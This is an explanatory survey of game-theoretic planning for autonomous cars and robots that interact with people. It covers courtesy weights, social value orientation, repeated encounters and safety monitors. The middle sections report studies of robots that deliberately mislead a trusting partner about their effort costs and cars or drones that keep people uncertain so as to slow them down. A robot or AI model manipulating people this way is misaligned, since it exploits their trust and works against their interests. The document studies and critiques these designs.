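$$C_R=C_R^{\text{self}}+\lambda_c\,\max\{0,\;C_H(\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H)-C_H^{\text{alt}}\}.$$

Here $C_H$ is the driver's cost under the car's plan, $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is what the driver's cost would have been in some alternative situation, and $\lambda_c$ is the weight on courtesy. The researchers tried three alternatives:

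- The car is not on the road at all.
- The car is there and does whatever is best for the driver.
- The car carries on as before, for example at the same speed.

In the merging game, an undisturbed driver holds speed and gets 3, while a driver who yields to a merging robot gets 1. The penalty for merging is therefore $2\lambda_c$. A robot that leads gets $3-2\lambda_c$ from merging and 1 from waiting, so it waits once $\lambda_c$ exceeds 1. The first two alternatives give this result, and so does the third if the robot has been driving in its own lane. But if the robot has already started to move over, "carrying on" means merging. The driver's alternative payoff is then only 1, so the robot can finish the merge without penalty, however large $\lambda_c$ is.

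In the table, the robot's choice can only switch abruptly. In the speed example, the robot chooses how far to intrude into the driver's lane, and courtesy gradually reduces the best intrusion from 0.29 at $\lambda_c=0$ to 0.12 at $\lambda_c=1$.

Because of the cut-off at zero, the car receives a penalty for making the driver worse off than in the alternative but no reward for making the driver better off. Sun and colleagues took this asymmetry from prospect theory, a psychological model in which people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. They also considered adding the driver's whole cost to the car's objective, but feared that a car penalized for costs it hadn't caused would drive too cautiously.

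That argument is weaker than it looks. The alternative cost doesn't depend on what the car does next, so subtracting it can affect the choice of plan only through the cut-off. Under the second alternative, the cut-off never applies, because no plan can leave the driver better off than one chosen entirely for the driver's benefit. That version of courtesy therefore produces exactly the same driving as adding $\lambda_c$ times the driver's cost.

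### How Sun and colleagues tested courtesy

In simulated lane changes, the more courteous a car was, the larger the gap it left when merging ahead of another driver, until the driver no longer had to brake. When the driver started out faster, the courteous car merged behind. At an intersection, a selfish car turned left immediately and made an oncoming driver brake, while a courteous one waited.

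The choice of alternative mattered when the driver wanted to turn right and the car was coming from the left. If the driver's inconvenience was measured against the car carrying on as before, going first added none, so the car went first. With either of the other two alternatives, it braked and let the driver turn.

In another simulation, the car had to use the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle, and a third vehicle was waiting behind the car. With a high enough courtesy weight, the car backed up to block the third vehicle until the oncoming driver had passed. The researchers had made the car courteous to the oncoming driver only, and they acknowledged that the manoeuvre may not be practical on real roads.

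"Courteous Autonomous Cars" tested whether people drive courteously, using 153 left lane changes on a Californian motorway from NGSIM, a public collection of vehicle paths filmed from nearby buildings. Two models were fitted to 100 of the lane changes by inverse reinforcement learning. One used features for speed, comfort, distance to the target lane and closeness to other cars, and the other added courtesy. On the remaining 53 lane changes, the model with courtesy planned paths closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind.

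An extra feature always helps to fit the training data but not necessarily new data, so the courtesy term captures something about how people drive. It may not be concern for others, since a driver who leaves a wide gap could be worried about being hit from behind. Adding the feature also cut the learned weight on speed about a hundredfold and raised the weight on smooth acceleration by about as much, so it is hard to treat any one weight as a measure of how much a driver cares about other people. The courteous car was also tried only with simulated drivers that followed the model, not with people.

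### Social value orientation

Schwarting and colleagues use an angle $\varphi$, called social value orientation, to weight a player's own payoff $r_1$ against the other player's payoff $r_2$:

$$g_1=\cos(\varphi)\,r_1+\sin(\varphi)\,r_2.$$

With the robot leading the merging game against a driver who cares only about their own payoff, the angle gives these values:

| Robot's angle | Name | What the robot maximises | Value of merging | Value of waiting |
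|---|---|---|---|---|
| −45° | Competitive | Its lead over the driver | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| 0° | Egoistic | Its own payoff | 3 | 1 |
| 45° | Prosocial | The sum of both payoffs | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 90° | Altruistic | The driver's payoff | 1 | 3 |

The robot switches from merging to waiting when $\varphi$ passes 45°. Dividing the formula by $\cos\varphi$ gives $r_1+\tan(\varphi)\,r_2$, so an angle between 0° and 90° is equivalent to a courtesy weight of $\tan\varphi$ when the cut-off doesn't apply. Since $\tan 45°=1$, both methods switch at the same point.

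The driver also has an angle, which affects what the robot should expect. If the robot merges, a driver at −45° values yielding at −1.41 and holding speed at 0, because a crash gives both players the same payoff. This driver therefore holds speed, and the cars crash. Few real drivers would value a crash this way, which is one reason to make safety a fixed constraint on the plan, as Schwarting and colleagues do, rather than a payoff that can be traded against others.

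They also had the planner look for a Nash equilibrium rather than make the car a leader, because in much traffic nobody can tell who leads. Letting the players revise their plans in turn can take too long, so the planner simultaneously solves the conditions that must hold at each player's optimum. In the merging game, however, merge-and-yield and wait-and-hold are both equilibria for every robot angle from 0° to 90°, so without an order of moves the angle no longer determines who goes first.

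### Estimating a driver's angle from behaviour

Schwarting and colleagues first learned reward functions from recorded driving. On the road, the car considers many possible angles for another driver, predicts the path that a driver with each angle would take, and compares it with the real path. If the two differ by a distance $d(\varphi)$, the likelihood of that angle is

$$L(\varphi)\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(\varphi)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

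where $\sigma$ sets how much mismatch the car tolerates. They also derived a version that scores each angle by how close the observed path is to being the best one for it.

In the speed example, while the robot stays in its lane, an egoistic driver drives at 1 and a prosocial driver slows to 0.93, closer to the 0.8 that suits the robot. If the robot initially considers the two types equally likely, uses $\sigma=0.03$, and sees a speed of 0.95, its belief that the driver is prosocial rises to about 77%.

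This calculation assumes that the driver knows what the robot wants. *SocialDriveGen* (2025), which presents a method for generating traffic simulations, criticises such models for this assumption. A driver can guess that other people want to be safe and comfortable but usually can't tell where they are trying to go, so the driver's concern for others can't extend to those goals.

The estimate also requires some interaction between the cars. In a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°, the estimate was vague at first, became accurate once the cars affected each other, and drifted away from the true angle after the merge.

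They tested the predictions on 92 real merges from NGSIM, comparing them with a baseline that treated other cars as obstacles keeping to their lanes. Modelling everyone as an egoistic player reduced the mean squared error in predicted position by 5%. Giving each driver the best-fitting constant angle reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%, so most of the improvement came from adding the angle to the game.

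I is not obvious that the angle measures a driver's values, though.

In one recorded merge, the driver in the target lane first looked egoistic, then prosocial while dropping back to open a gap, then egoistic again after closing it. People's values rarely change twice in a few seconds, so the angle probably describes what the driver was doing at that moment. *SocialTraj* (2025), a more recent prediction method, treats the angle as constant during a short interaction. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others, but this may be because drivers have to merge when their lane is ending.

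A car can get better at predicting other drivers without becoming more considerate of them. In a simulated left turn, the car waited for two egoistic drivers and turned in front of an altruistic one who had slowed down. A selfish car could use the same estimate of drivers' altruism to find the people most likely to give way. How much the car cares about them depends on its own social value orientation angle, which someone has to set.

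*Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 survey, reports that models using social value orientation produce more realistic interactions than purely selfish models. The main obstacles it lists are the computation required and the difficulty of inferring each driver's orientation in real time. It describes game-based planning as mature enough to build into highway driving systems, but still maturing for roundabouts and intersections without traffic lights.

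### Comparing one person's loss with another's

An angle of 45° treats two people equally only if their payoffs are in the same units. If we double the driver's payoffs in the merging game, the driver makes the same choices, but the robot now switches to waiting at about 27°, or at a courtesy weight of 0.5.

Inverse reinforcement learning can't provide a common unit for comparing drivers' payoffs, because larger payoffs and a higher reliability $\beta$ have the same effect on a driver's behaviour. A car that fixed $\beta$ at 1 and learned each driver's payoffs separately would conclude that consistent drivers had more at stake than erratic ones, and would give their interests more weight. Learning one reward function for everybody avoids this, but then the car gives a driver rushing to hospital the same weight as one going shopping.

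Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, measured everyone's loss in travel time. They studied how cars choose routes through a city, and gave each automated car the reward

$$r_i=-e_i-\beta m_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the car's own travel time and $m_i$ is the total time it adds to everyone else's trips, compared with a simulation in which that car is absent. ($\beta$ here is the weight on other people, not the reliability of a driver.) This is Sun and colleagues' first alternative, extended to all road users and without the cut-off.

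In a simulation of Ingolstadt, Germany, with 1,035 vehicles, 40% of them automated, selfish automated cars made human drivers' trips 1.7% longer than before the automated cars arrived. Giving other people's interests a weight of 0.1 reduced this increase to 1.1%, and the automated cars lost nothing. Raising the weight to 0.2 helped human drivers by only another 0.1 percentage points, while the automated cars lost 1.3 points and traffic as a whole lost 0.5.

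That decline is odd, because at a weight of 1 a car's reward improves exactly when its choice reduces total travel time. The cars learned independently and probably settled on a poor combination of routes, so the result is not good evidence against giving other people more weight.

Courtesy also put cars at a disadvantage when others didn't practise it. When only the 10% of automated cars with the largest effect on traffic were subject to the penalty, their trips became 0.2% longer than before automation, while the selfish automated cars' trips became 4.2% shorter. A passenger would therefore have a reason to choose a selfish car.

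### Who sets the weight

The two research groups disagree about whether to choose the weight by copying human drivers. Schwarting and colleagues want the car to behave as much like a human as possible, because people can then predict it. Sun and colleagues warn that a model of how people drive may not be what we want a car to optimise, and suggest that designers could make cars more courteous than people, especially when they carry no passengers. Schwarting and colleagues would also let the user set the angle, or let it change with the situation so that the car becomes more competitive during a merge, for example. *Learn2Drive* (2025) also varies the angle, making it smaller when traffic flows freely.

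Companies already make comparable choices. Waymo's product director, Chris Ludwick, told the Wall Street Journal that the company has been trying to make its robotaxis "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said the change was necessary to expand in San Francisco and that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. A Waymo car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get round it. A pedestrian described a less welcome change to Bindley, saying that a car accelerated as soon as he had cleared its front.

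The experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) recommended courteous driving to earn other road users' trust, but warned against caution that disrupts traffic.

Ludwick described an aim without giving a formula, and a more assertive car doesn't necessarily give other people less weight. In the merging game, a robot that leads also switches from waiting to merging when it assigns a higher probability to the driver yielding, so someone watching the car may not be able to tell better prediction from less concern for others.

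In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The regulator cited repeated entries into active construction zones, which is a different problem from how much room a car gives other drivers. Waymo said the incidents near one construction site caused no collisions or injuries, and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving.

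Tesla's driver-assistance system lets the person in the car choose a speed profile, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". More assertive profiles have a higher maximum speed, according to release notes quoted by The Autopian. The driver must supervise the system, and the US road safety regulator holds the driver fully responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). Other road users bear some of the risk of the chosen profile but have no say in it. A single weight doesn't solve the wider problem of how one robot should serve several people who disagree.

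### Whether selfish drivers should get less

If the robot counts only the driver's own payoff, it gives prosocial, altruistic and egoistic drivers the same consideration. Counting everything the driver wants, including any concern for others, would put generous drivers at a disadvantage, even though it might seem more respectful. A driver with an angle above 45° would prefer the robot to go first, so the robot would merge ahead of that driver but wait for a selfish one.

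Giving selfish drivers less weight would remove that advantage, but it would rely on an angle that changes within seconds and may reflect the road more than the driver. It could also be dangerous, because the robot most needs to avoid drivers who seem determined to hold their speed.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, found that good coordination depends on how the two players' behaviour combines. They had 96 people play 3,456 rounds of a game in which one player controlled a pedestrian, the other controlled a car, and both wanted to cross first. In the smoothest rounds, the players' angles quickly came to add up to about 90°, with one pushing ahead and the other giving way. The sum stayed below 90° when they crashed and rose above it when both held back. Some of this follows from the method, because Yang and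 colleagues calculated the angles from the players' speeds and distances. But the results do show why a car that always yields is not the ideal partner, because when both players give way, neither uses the gap.

By this rule, the best reply to a pushy driver is to give way. Position and starting speed also affected who went first, so a car could insist on going first when it has a clear advantage. The players didn't know who their partner was in any round, so they couldn't learn that a particular partner always backed down, whereas people who meet recognisable robotaxis every day can learn whether those cars back down.

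## People who adapt to the robot over repeated encounters

A car that plans as a leader predicts that a human driver will respond to the same manoeuvre in the same way every time, even if the driver has already seen it thirty times. People learn from each encounter what a robot can do and when it will back down. This learning helps both sides if they share a goal, and the robot may benefit from speeding it up. If their goals differ, the robot can take advantage of whatever the person hasn't yet learned.

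### Failing on purpose to teach a partner

In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017), people cleared a table with a robot arm over three rounds. The person put cups in a blue bin and the robot put bottles in a red one. Both received the same payoff, the number of objects in the bins at the end of the round.

The person began with a wrong idea of the robot's abilities. The robot didn't know where a green bin stood, so when it reached for a bottle it could knock the blue bin off the table. It also couldn't lift the farther bottle while that bottle was full of water. The payoffs were:

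| Robot's action | Person clears the cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The robot chooses a row first, and the person responds with the action that is best under the payoffs they believe in. At first they see no reason to do anything but clear the cups. After the robot plays a row, the person learns the true payoffs in that row with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise learns nothing. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.9.

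The robot therefore has to choose between doing well now and showing the person something useful. Trying both bottles earns nothing in the first round. It earns an average of $0.9\times4=3.6$ in the second and 3.96 in the third, because a person who didn't learn the first time gets another chance. The total is 7.56, compared with 6.78 for going after the nearer bottle three times and 6 for staying idle. With only two rounds, staying idle would earn more (4 compared with 3.6). Failing on purpose is worthwhile only if people learn quickly and enough rounds remain for them to use what they learned. With three rounds, the robot should stay idle if $\alpha$ is below about 0.63.

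Planning is harder when the robot can't tell whether the person has learned a row. For each of its $m$ actions, it must then track whether the person has never seen that action's row, may have learned it or has certainly learned it, which gives $3^m$ combinations. If the robot can find out, for example by asking, Nikolaidis and colleagues proved that a simple rule is optimal. Once the person has learned a row, the robot should keep playing the best row learned so far. This is because trying an unfamiliar row is most useful when many rounds remain, so if it were worth doing later, it would have been worth doing earlier.

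An experiment with 60 participants compared a robot using the row-by-row model with one that assumed anyone who learned part of the table learned all of it. The second robot picked up the nearer bottle first, then went for both, expecting the person to have emptied the farther one. In the version where the robot had to infer what people knew, six out of ten participants had not emptied it. The robot using the row-by-row model earned 42% more in that version, and 52% more when an experimenter asked participants after each round what they would do next.

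People learned more slowly than the model assumed. In the second round, 73% of those working with the row-by-row robot emptied the bottle, rather than the assumed 90%, though all of them did so in the third. This error did not undermine the plan, because 0.73 is still above 0.63. The 73% may overstate how much participants learned, since three of the eleven had already emptied the bottle in the first round, before seeing the robot fail, and explained that there was time to do it. The experimenter also told participants when the robot had failed and briefly explained torque, which is help that people using a robot at home might not get.

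### Misleading a partner who trusts the robot

A robot that fails to lift a full bottle teaches people something true, but Losey and Sadigh's *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* showed that a robot with a different objective can use the same kind of action to mislead people.

In their example, a person and a robot carry plates to a table in two steps. Each can carry up to two plates per step, but they can't both carry at once. Each gains 1 for every plate on the table at the end, whoever brought it, and loses $\theta u^2$ for the effort of carrying $u$ plates. The value of $\theta$ is 0.2 for the robot ($\theta_R$) and 0.25 for the person ($\theta_H$).

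Carrying two plates is better than carrying one if $2-4\theta>1-\theta$, which means $\theta<1/3$. Losey and Sadigh assume that the robot does the work when both players are below this threshold. If the person knew $\theta_R$, the robot would therefore carry two plates in each step. It would get $4-0.2\times8=2.4$, and the person would get 4.

Now suppose the person doesn't know $\theta_R$ but trusts the robot, meaning they assume it acts as it would if they did know. The robot brings one plate, so the person concludes that $\theta_R$ is between 1/3 and 1, which would mean carrying is hard for the robot. In the next step, the person brings two plates and the robot does nothing. The robot gets 2.8 and the person gets 2. The trick raises the robot's payoff by 0.4 and lowers the person's by 2.

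Even a fully rational person who knows that the robot may be acting to influence their beliefs can be misled. If they already thought that its effort cost was probably low, seeing it carry one plate doesn't change their mind, so the robot carries all four. But if they initially consider every value from 0 to 1.5 equally likely, the robot can mislead them by carrying only one.

The person can also benefit. In a simulation where both players pushed a table towards a goal, the robot began by pulling it the wrong way, which led the person to take over. Both ended with lower costs than when the robot just pushed. The simulated person had initially estimated the robot's effort cost at about 0.1, when the true value averaged 5, and the robot's pulling partly corrected that estimate.

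Losey and Sadigh also had ten people balance a simulated pendulum with a robot that sometimes unbalanced it at the start to get them involved. Participants did more of the work than with a robot that always helped, and the pendulum stayed upright for less time. They felt they understood the two robots about equally well, but they were much less inclined to think the first robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright (3.45 out of 7, compared with 5.60). Losey and Sadigh count this as a successful deception because the robot's reward did include keeping the pendulum upright. The reward also included making the person do more, so participants who suspected a different objective were partly right.

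The proposed use is rehabilitation, where patients who get too much help don't exercise enough. That is a good reason for a robot to help less, but the robot could also tell the patient why.

### Drivers who stop yielding

A trick works best on someone who hasn't seen it before. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested whether the standard Stackelberg planner keeps its effect on drivers who meet it again and again. They gave the car the reward

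$$r_R=-v_H-10\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{collision}],$$

where $v_H$ is the driver's speed and the last term is a penalty of 10 for a crash. The drivers earned points for making progress, so apart from avoiding crashes the two sides wanted opposite things.

Each participant met the car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The 45 online participants watched an animation of the car's approach and chose whether to yield or pass. Another ten people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They first practised without the robot car until they reached expert scores, so that getting used to the simulator wouldn't look like adapting to the car.

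Online participants yielded significantly less in their last encounters than in their first, except at the roundabout (p = .248). They had rarely yielded there to begin with, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. Simulator participants got significantly farther by the end in all three settings, including the roundabout.

The researchers treat this as a failure of the planner, which assumes that a person's response never changes. But the drivers succeeded, because they learned to stop the car's attempts to slow them down.

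### Keeping people unsure

The researchers then tried to preserve the car's influence by making it harder to predict. Their simplest change adds random noise to the planned actions, within limits meant to keep the noise from causing a crash. The other two changes add a bonus to the robot's reward:

$$R_R+\lambda H(\xi)\qquad\text{or}\qquad R_R+\lambda H(b^{i+1}).$$

In the first formula, $\xi$ is the path that the person and robot take together. The bonus, called state entropy, rewards variety. Computing it exactly takes too long, so the robot instead measures how far a planned path is from the most similar path it remembers.

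In the second formula, $b^{i+1}$ is the person's belief at the next encounter about whether the robot is trying to avoid a collision. The bonus is the entropy of this belief, which is highest when the person has no idea. The robot is therefore rewarded for making the person more uncertain about it, whereas the car that nudged drivers to find out whether they were paying attention was rewarded for reducing its own uncertainty about them.

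In the merging game, holding speed is the driver's better choice only if the probability that the robot will wait is above 11/14, or about 79%. A driver who is 95% sure that the robot will wait should therefore hold speed, while one who thinks the chance is 50% should yield, even if the robot would in fact have waited.

In simulations with five kinds of artificial driver, belief entropy slowed all of them more than the standard planner or added noise did. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues then tested it on 11 people who walked across a room to fetch blocks while a drone crossed their path. The drone reversed if the person insisted on going first. Each person met the drone 25 times with the standard controller and 25 times with belief entropy.

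The standard drone always gave way at the same distance. The belief-entropy drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way only when the person was very close. The researchers measured influence by how long each drone spent reversing, and the belief-entropy drone spent significantly less time doing so.

This is weaker evidence of lasting influence than it sounds. The standard drone reversed more in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the change wasn't significant (p = .09), so the study doesn't clearly show that the standard drone's influence faded. Some of the difference between the drones may also come from the distances at which they give way, since a drone that sometimes waits longer can spend less time reversing even if people don't change how they walk.

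### The cost of being hard to read

Roboticists have usually tried to make robots easier to read. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) explains two ways of doing this. Predictable motion is what people expect when they already know the robot's goal. Legible motion lets people who don't know the goal work it out early. If an arm is reaching for the left of two cups, going straight to the cup is predictable, but swinging out to the left is more legible because it soon rules out the other cup. Studies have found that legible motion can make people feel safer and more comfortable around a robot and trust it more.

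People could see where the belief-entropy drone was heading, but they couldn't predict how close they would have to get before it gave way, which matters more to someone about to walk into its path. The designers knew the distance at which it would reverse, and both controllers penalised collisions. The drone avoided giving way by leaving people unsure of that distance, when knowing it would have let them walk on safely.

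This can go wrong in two ways. People who take the doubt seriously give up their turn and have to stay on guard. Others have stopped taking it seriously and walk on, so their safety depends on the drone reversing at the shorter distance.

An openly committed robot, like the car with its front wheels over the line, can make people yield without keeping them uncertain about what it will do. That uncertainty, or belief entropy, is useful to robots that can't commit in this way, since they will always back off in the end. A rule about who goes first would remove much of the need for either commitment or uncertainty. The online participants at the roundabout hardly yielded even in their first encounters, and if the researchers are right about the reason, a shared idea of who had priority mattered more than anything the car did.

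### A model of how people's habits change

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, replaced the fixed driver with one whose way of responding can itself change:

$$a_H^t=\pi_H(s^t,z^t),$$
$$z^{t+1}=g_s(s^t,a_R^t,a_H^t,z^t,\phi^t),$$
$$\phi^{t+1}=g_l(s^t,a_R^t,a_H^t,\phi^t).$$

Here $s$ is the physical state, $a_R$ and $a_H$ are the robot's and the person's actions, $z$ is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively, and $\phi$ is the rule by which the person changes strategy. A driver might begin by slowing down whenever the robot car merges in front, then switch to speeding up to block it.

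The robot can see $s$ but has to infer $z$ and $\phi$ from what the person does, so the problem is a POMDP. The robot plans with a belief about both and accounts for how its actions now will change the person's responses later.

The standard Stackelberg planner is a special case that assumes the person can see the robot's whole upcoming plan and nothing else about the person ever changes. The belief-entropy drone is an approximation that looks only one change of belief ahead. The 2025 paper includes the same drone experiment under the name "One-Step", so the two papers' drone results are a single piece of evidence.

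In one simulation, the driver started as a follower but became a leader if the car had merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters. After a crash, the driver went back to following. Over 100 encounters, the car that modelled these switches slowed the driver more and had fewer collisions than the car using the standard planner.

In the new experiment, 20 people drove in a simulator against three versions of the car: the standard planner, the standard planner with noise, and the new planner. Each person met each version 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, for 180 encounters per person. The new planner held drivers back significantly more than either of the others in both settings. It had fewer collisions than both at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy version on the highway.

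Random variation wasn't enough to stop participants from learning to get round the noisy car, because a merge with a slight wobble is still recognisable as the same merge. They found the new car harder to predict than the noisy one and felt that they had to change their own driving more for it.

In this framework, a robot influences a person when it earns more reward than it would with its original policy and the person behaves differently. This definition does not depend on whether the person is better or worse off. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues warn that uncontrolled influence can harm people, and describe their method as a way to regulate it. In the driving experiment, though, the car earned its reward by slowing people down.

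The evidence also covers only repeated laboratory encounters between one person and one robot. With more people, the robot must infer more strategies and rules, and planning soon becomes intractable. The framework models what people do, and influencing what they want raises further problems.

### Pedestrians who learn that a car always stops

Drivers in these experiments had to work out when a pushy car would give in. A car that always gives in is much easier to work out. The transport researcher Adam Millard-Ball described the result in his 2016 paper *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, using the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

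Pedestrians already play a version of this game with drivers. Millard-Ball argues that they usually give way to cars even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car is neither drunk nor distracted and obeys the law, so pedestrians can step out in front of it with impunity as long as it has room to brake.

Even a small chance that the driver won't stop can deter a pedestrian from stepping out. Suppose that giving way delays the pedestrian by one second and that being hit is as bad as losing $C$ seconds. If the car fails to stop with probability $p$, stepping out carries an expected loss of $pC$ seconds, so it is better than giving way only when $p<1/C$. If $C$ is a million, a one-in-a-million chance of being hit is enough to make the pedestrian indifferent. If $p$ is zero, stepping out is always better, however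 terrible a collision would be.

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara et al., 2018) turns this into a game with many turns, called Sequential Chicken. The car and the pedestrian approach the same point along two lines of squares. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to advance one square or two. If their choices differ, the faster player crosses first. If they keep making the same choice, they get closer to a collision. The paper solves the game backwards, replacing each later position with its equilibrium value. Each player's probability of yielding rises as they approach but never reaches 1, so the threat of not yielding remains.

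Taken literally, this means programming a car to accept a small chance of hitting someone. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) considers a milder threat, in which the car comes uncomfortably close. By the calculation above, the car must carry out a milder threat more often. If an uncomfortable approach is as bad as losing three seconds, the car must come that close more than a third of the time to deter anybody.

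Soni and Fox ran the game on a real vehicle with 27 pedestrians, who each crossed in front of it 20 times. The pedestrians' choices best fitted a model in which a crash was only as bad as a three-second delay, though the researchers would expect people to treat a real collision as being as bad as something like millions of seconds of delay. Much of the gap is probably because the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and a person on board could cut the power at any moment. The low figure may also reflect discomfort at a near miss instead of fear of being hit.

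The operator made three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without that protection. There were only three incidents, but they are a direct example of people taking advantage of a guarantee that they won't be hurt.

The experiment had no always-yielding car for comparison, so it doesn't show that playing chicken gets a car through traffic faster. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested crossings, but the experimenter kept moving the vehicle's starting point to make the contests close.

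Evidence on whether people already exploit automated cars is mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) describes an Australian survey of 493 people, who were more willing to make a risky crossing in front of an automated vehicle than a human-driven one. In an experiment in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, participants also took more advantage of automated vehicles when the human-driven ones posed a greater risk, and some said they crossed "without hesitation". But the pedestrians surveyed for *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* were more cautious around automated vehicles in all but one scenario. Surveys can't settle the question, because people who have rarely encountered an automated car haven't had the chance to learn how it behaves.

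A robot can also respond to this learning by tracking how the person's expectations change, instead of making a threat. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *AToM* that people may keep their distance from a robot at first and come closer once they have seen that it avoids them. After every observation, their robot updates its estimate of how the person expects both of them to move, including their top speeds and the distance each likes to keep. In a simulated doorway, the researchers scripted a person to become steadily more assertive over 15 rounds. When the robot predicted this person's movements with an older, fixed model of pedestrians, it came within half a metre of the person in seven rounds, which the researchers counted as collisions. Because the change was scripted, the simulation tests how well the robot keeps up with it but doesn't measure how often real people change in this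 way.

Pedestrians who step out in front of cars are not obviously a problem to solve. Millard-Ball suggests that cities could keep traffic moving with fences, fewer crosswalks and stricter enforcement against jaywalking. They could also accept slow cars in dense areas, give pedestrians more of the street, and move passenger drop-offs to the edge of the district.

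## Working out whether the person or the robot is leading

The robot-first planner models every driver as a follower, but nobody assigns roles on the road, and a wrong guess about who is leading can have serious consequences. For example, a pedestrian who steps out in front of a car has taken the lead, regardless of how the car's planner modeled the interaction.

In the merging game, suppose the driver holds speed regardless of the robot with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise responds to what the robot does. Merging then earns the robot

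$$3(1-\varepsilon)-10\varepsilon=3-13\varepsilon$$

on average. Waiting earns 1, because both kinds of driver hold speed when the robot waits. Merging is therefore better only if $\varepsilon<2/13$, or about 15%. The threshold is low because merging in front of a driver who won't yield costs the robot 11 compared with waiting, whereas waiting for a driver who would have yielded costs it only 2.

The robot can reduce its uncertainty by watching the driver. Suppose it edges towards the lane, and that at each moment a following driver eases off with probability 0.7 and a leading driver with probability 0.2. If the robot starts at even odds and sees the driver ease off once, the probability that the driver is leading drops to 0.22, which is still too high to merge. If the driver eases off again, it drops to 0.08 and the robot should merge. Robots use the same Bayesian calculation to infer what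 a driver wants.

### Role inference in a safety monitor

Some robots have a safety monitor, a program that overrides the planner only when a collision is close. The usual monitor computes the unsafe set, which is every combination of positions and speeds from which the other driver could force a crash within a given time, whatever the robot did. This calculation is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so it treats the other driver as someone trying to crash. Because hardly any drivers are trying to crash, the monitor keeps intervening when nothing is wrong.

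*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* describes a monitor that shrinks the unsafe set when the driver behaves predictably. It has a model for each role:

$$P(\mathbf{u}_H\mid\text{follow},\beta)\propto e^{\beta R_H(x,\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H)},\qquad P(\mathbf{u}_H\mid\text{lead},\beta)\propto e^{\beta R_H(x,\mathbf{u}_R^*(\mathbf{u}_H),\mathbf{u}_H)}.$$

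A following driver chooses a path that suits the robot's current path. A leading driver judges each path by how well it would turn out if the robot made its best response, $\mathbf{u}_R^*(\mathbf{u}_H)$. The reliability $\beta$ also measures how much the robot should trust the model, since a driver whose behaviour fits neither role looks like one who picks at random. The robot keeps a joint belief about the role and $\beta$, and updates it by Bayes' rule from the driver's recent path.

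The monitor averages its predictions over this belief and discards any driver path with a probability below 0.001. It then solves the worst-case game again, with the driver limited to the range of acceleration, braking and steering in the remaining paths. Over the two seconds the monitor looks ahead, a driver who accelerates at 4 metres per second squared travels 8 metres further than one who keeps a steady speed. A robot that can rule out that acceleration can use much of the extra space. If the driver's actions stop fitting either role, the belief shifts to the lowest $\beta$, every path becomes about equally likely, and the monitor guards against all of them again.

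The researchers tested this on simulated drivers at a roundabout, with 20 interactions per test. When the driver behaved as the model predicted, the new monitor took over for an average of 4.7 time steps, compared with 23.3 for the worst-case monitor, and the robot's reward rose by about 28%. When the driver was distracted and never changed acceleration or steering, the two monitors took over for almost the same time, 41.7 and 42.1 steps. Neither monitor allowed a collision.

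Both parts of the belief were necessary. A version that inferred the role but always relied on the model collided with the distracted driver in 25% of interactions. Another version kept $\beta$ but assumed that drivers ignore the robot. It never collided, but even with a cooperative driver it intervened about as often as the worst-case monitor, because its model didn't account for the driver making room.

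The guarantee holds only while the driver's controls stay within the predicted range, and a driver who has behaved like a follower for several seconds can suddenly accelerate before the robot updates its belief. Discarding only very unlikely paths reduces this danger, but the probabilities come from the same model that might be wrong. The researchers also replayed 200 recorded interactions between real drivers. Their monitor classed some as unsafe, but fewer than the worst-case monitor did. A replay can't show how those drivers would have reacted to the robot.

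### Persuading a driver to give way

The monitor adjusts its level of caution to the driver's role. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) presents a car designed to change that role.

In their model, a follower chooses the path with the best worst case, and a leader assumes that the other player is a follower:

$$\mathbf{u}_f^*\in\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_f}\min_{\mathbf{u}_l}R_f(\mathbf{u}_l,\mathbf{u}_f),\qquad \mathbf{u}_l^*\in\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_l}R_l(\mathbf{u}_l,\mathbf{u}_f^*).$$

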